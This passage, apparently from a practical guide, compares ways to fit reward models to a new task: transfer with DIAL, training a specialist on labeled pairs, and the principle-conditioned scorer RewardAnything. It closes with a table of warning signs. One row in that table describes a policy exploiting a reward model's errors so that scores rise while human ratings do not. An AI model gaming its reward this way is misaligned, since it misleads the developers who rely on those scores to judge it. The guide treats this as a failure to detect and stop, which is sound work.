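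DIAL saves labeling but needs a lot of other data. The experiments used between 13,000 and 130,000 unlabeled examples of the new task, and the method requires the original preference pairs, which many developers don't publish. Wu and Choudhury warn that training can be unstable and that the model may match up the wrong features of the two tasks. The method also assumes that the same preferences hold in both tasks, so it can't teach a reward model that the provider's customers want shorter answers.

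### Train a specialist

The essay results strongly support buying labels when the new task is very different. The essay specialist learned from about 15,000 scored essays, and the specialists for Reddit answers learned from 13,000 to 20,000 pairs each. Labeling 20,000 pairs at two minutes each takes about 670 hours, compared with under seven hours for the test sample. General training sets are even larger, and the smallest described in *RewardUQ* has about 62,000 pairs.

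Published preference data can reduce the cost if the team reuses a good model's recipe and adds pairs from its own task. The base model also needs testing, because *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports large differences in performance when only the base model changed. Training a few small versions on different base models before collecting all the labels would be a sensible precaution.

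### Use a scorer that takes the criterion as text

If the team mainly disagrees with the reward model's criterion, it may not need new training data. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter generative reward model that takes a written principle as input, such as a preference for concise language without jargon, and ranks responses by it. After training on 150 principles, the model ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly on 50 others, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Three ordinary reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%.

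Four language models, including GPT-4.1, labeled the test items, and the training labels came from a similar process. People then removed test items they thought were wrong. The results therefore show that RewardAnything applies new criteria much as those language models do, which may differ from how the provider's customers would apply them.

The wording of the principle strongly affects accuracy. On hard pairs where the wrong answer was longer and better formatted, accuracy was 82.5% with an instruction to consider only correctness, and 81.6% with one that put correctness first and used length to break ties. Simply asking for accurate and detailed answers worked less well than the vague instruction "Good responses are preferred." A principle with several aims should therefore rank them, and the team should test the exact wording it will use.

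RewardAnything ranks ten responses in one call, whereas comparing every pair would take 45 calls. But it has to write out its reasoning first, so it will usually be slower than a reward model that outputs only a number. Without the reasoning step, its accuracy fell to 73.9%. A new principle also can't supply missing knowledge. If the scorer hasn't learned which router light indicates a broken line, adding a principle that favors accuracy won't help.

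### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The card gives no data sources, tests or limits | Nobody has shown that the model suits the task | Treat every use as untested and label a sample |
| The model barely beats the rule of picking the longer response | Its scores may mostly reflect length | Test it on pairs of similar length; reject it if accuracy is near 50% |
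| Accuracy is good overall but poor on one kind of question | That kind of question may be outside its domain of validity | Confirm with new pairs, then restrict its use |
| Scores rise during training but human ratings don't | The policy may be exploiting the scorer's errors | Stop and return to the checkpoint that people rated best |
| Two reward models disagree more often than they did at first | The policy's responses may have become unfamiliar to one of them | Label some of the disputed pairs and a random sample |
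| Reward models agree with each other but not with people | They may share an error | Rely on the human labels and look for a scorer with different training data |
| Confidence stays high while accuracy falls | The inputs may be slightly outside the model's range | Stop using confidence to decide which outputs to check |
| The share of responses above a cutoff jumps when a language or prompt type is added | The level of the scores may have shifted | Set separate cutoffs using labeled examples |
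| A detector flags many more responses | The subject may be new, or only the format | Read a sample before blocking anything |
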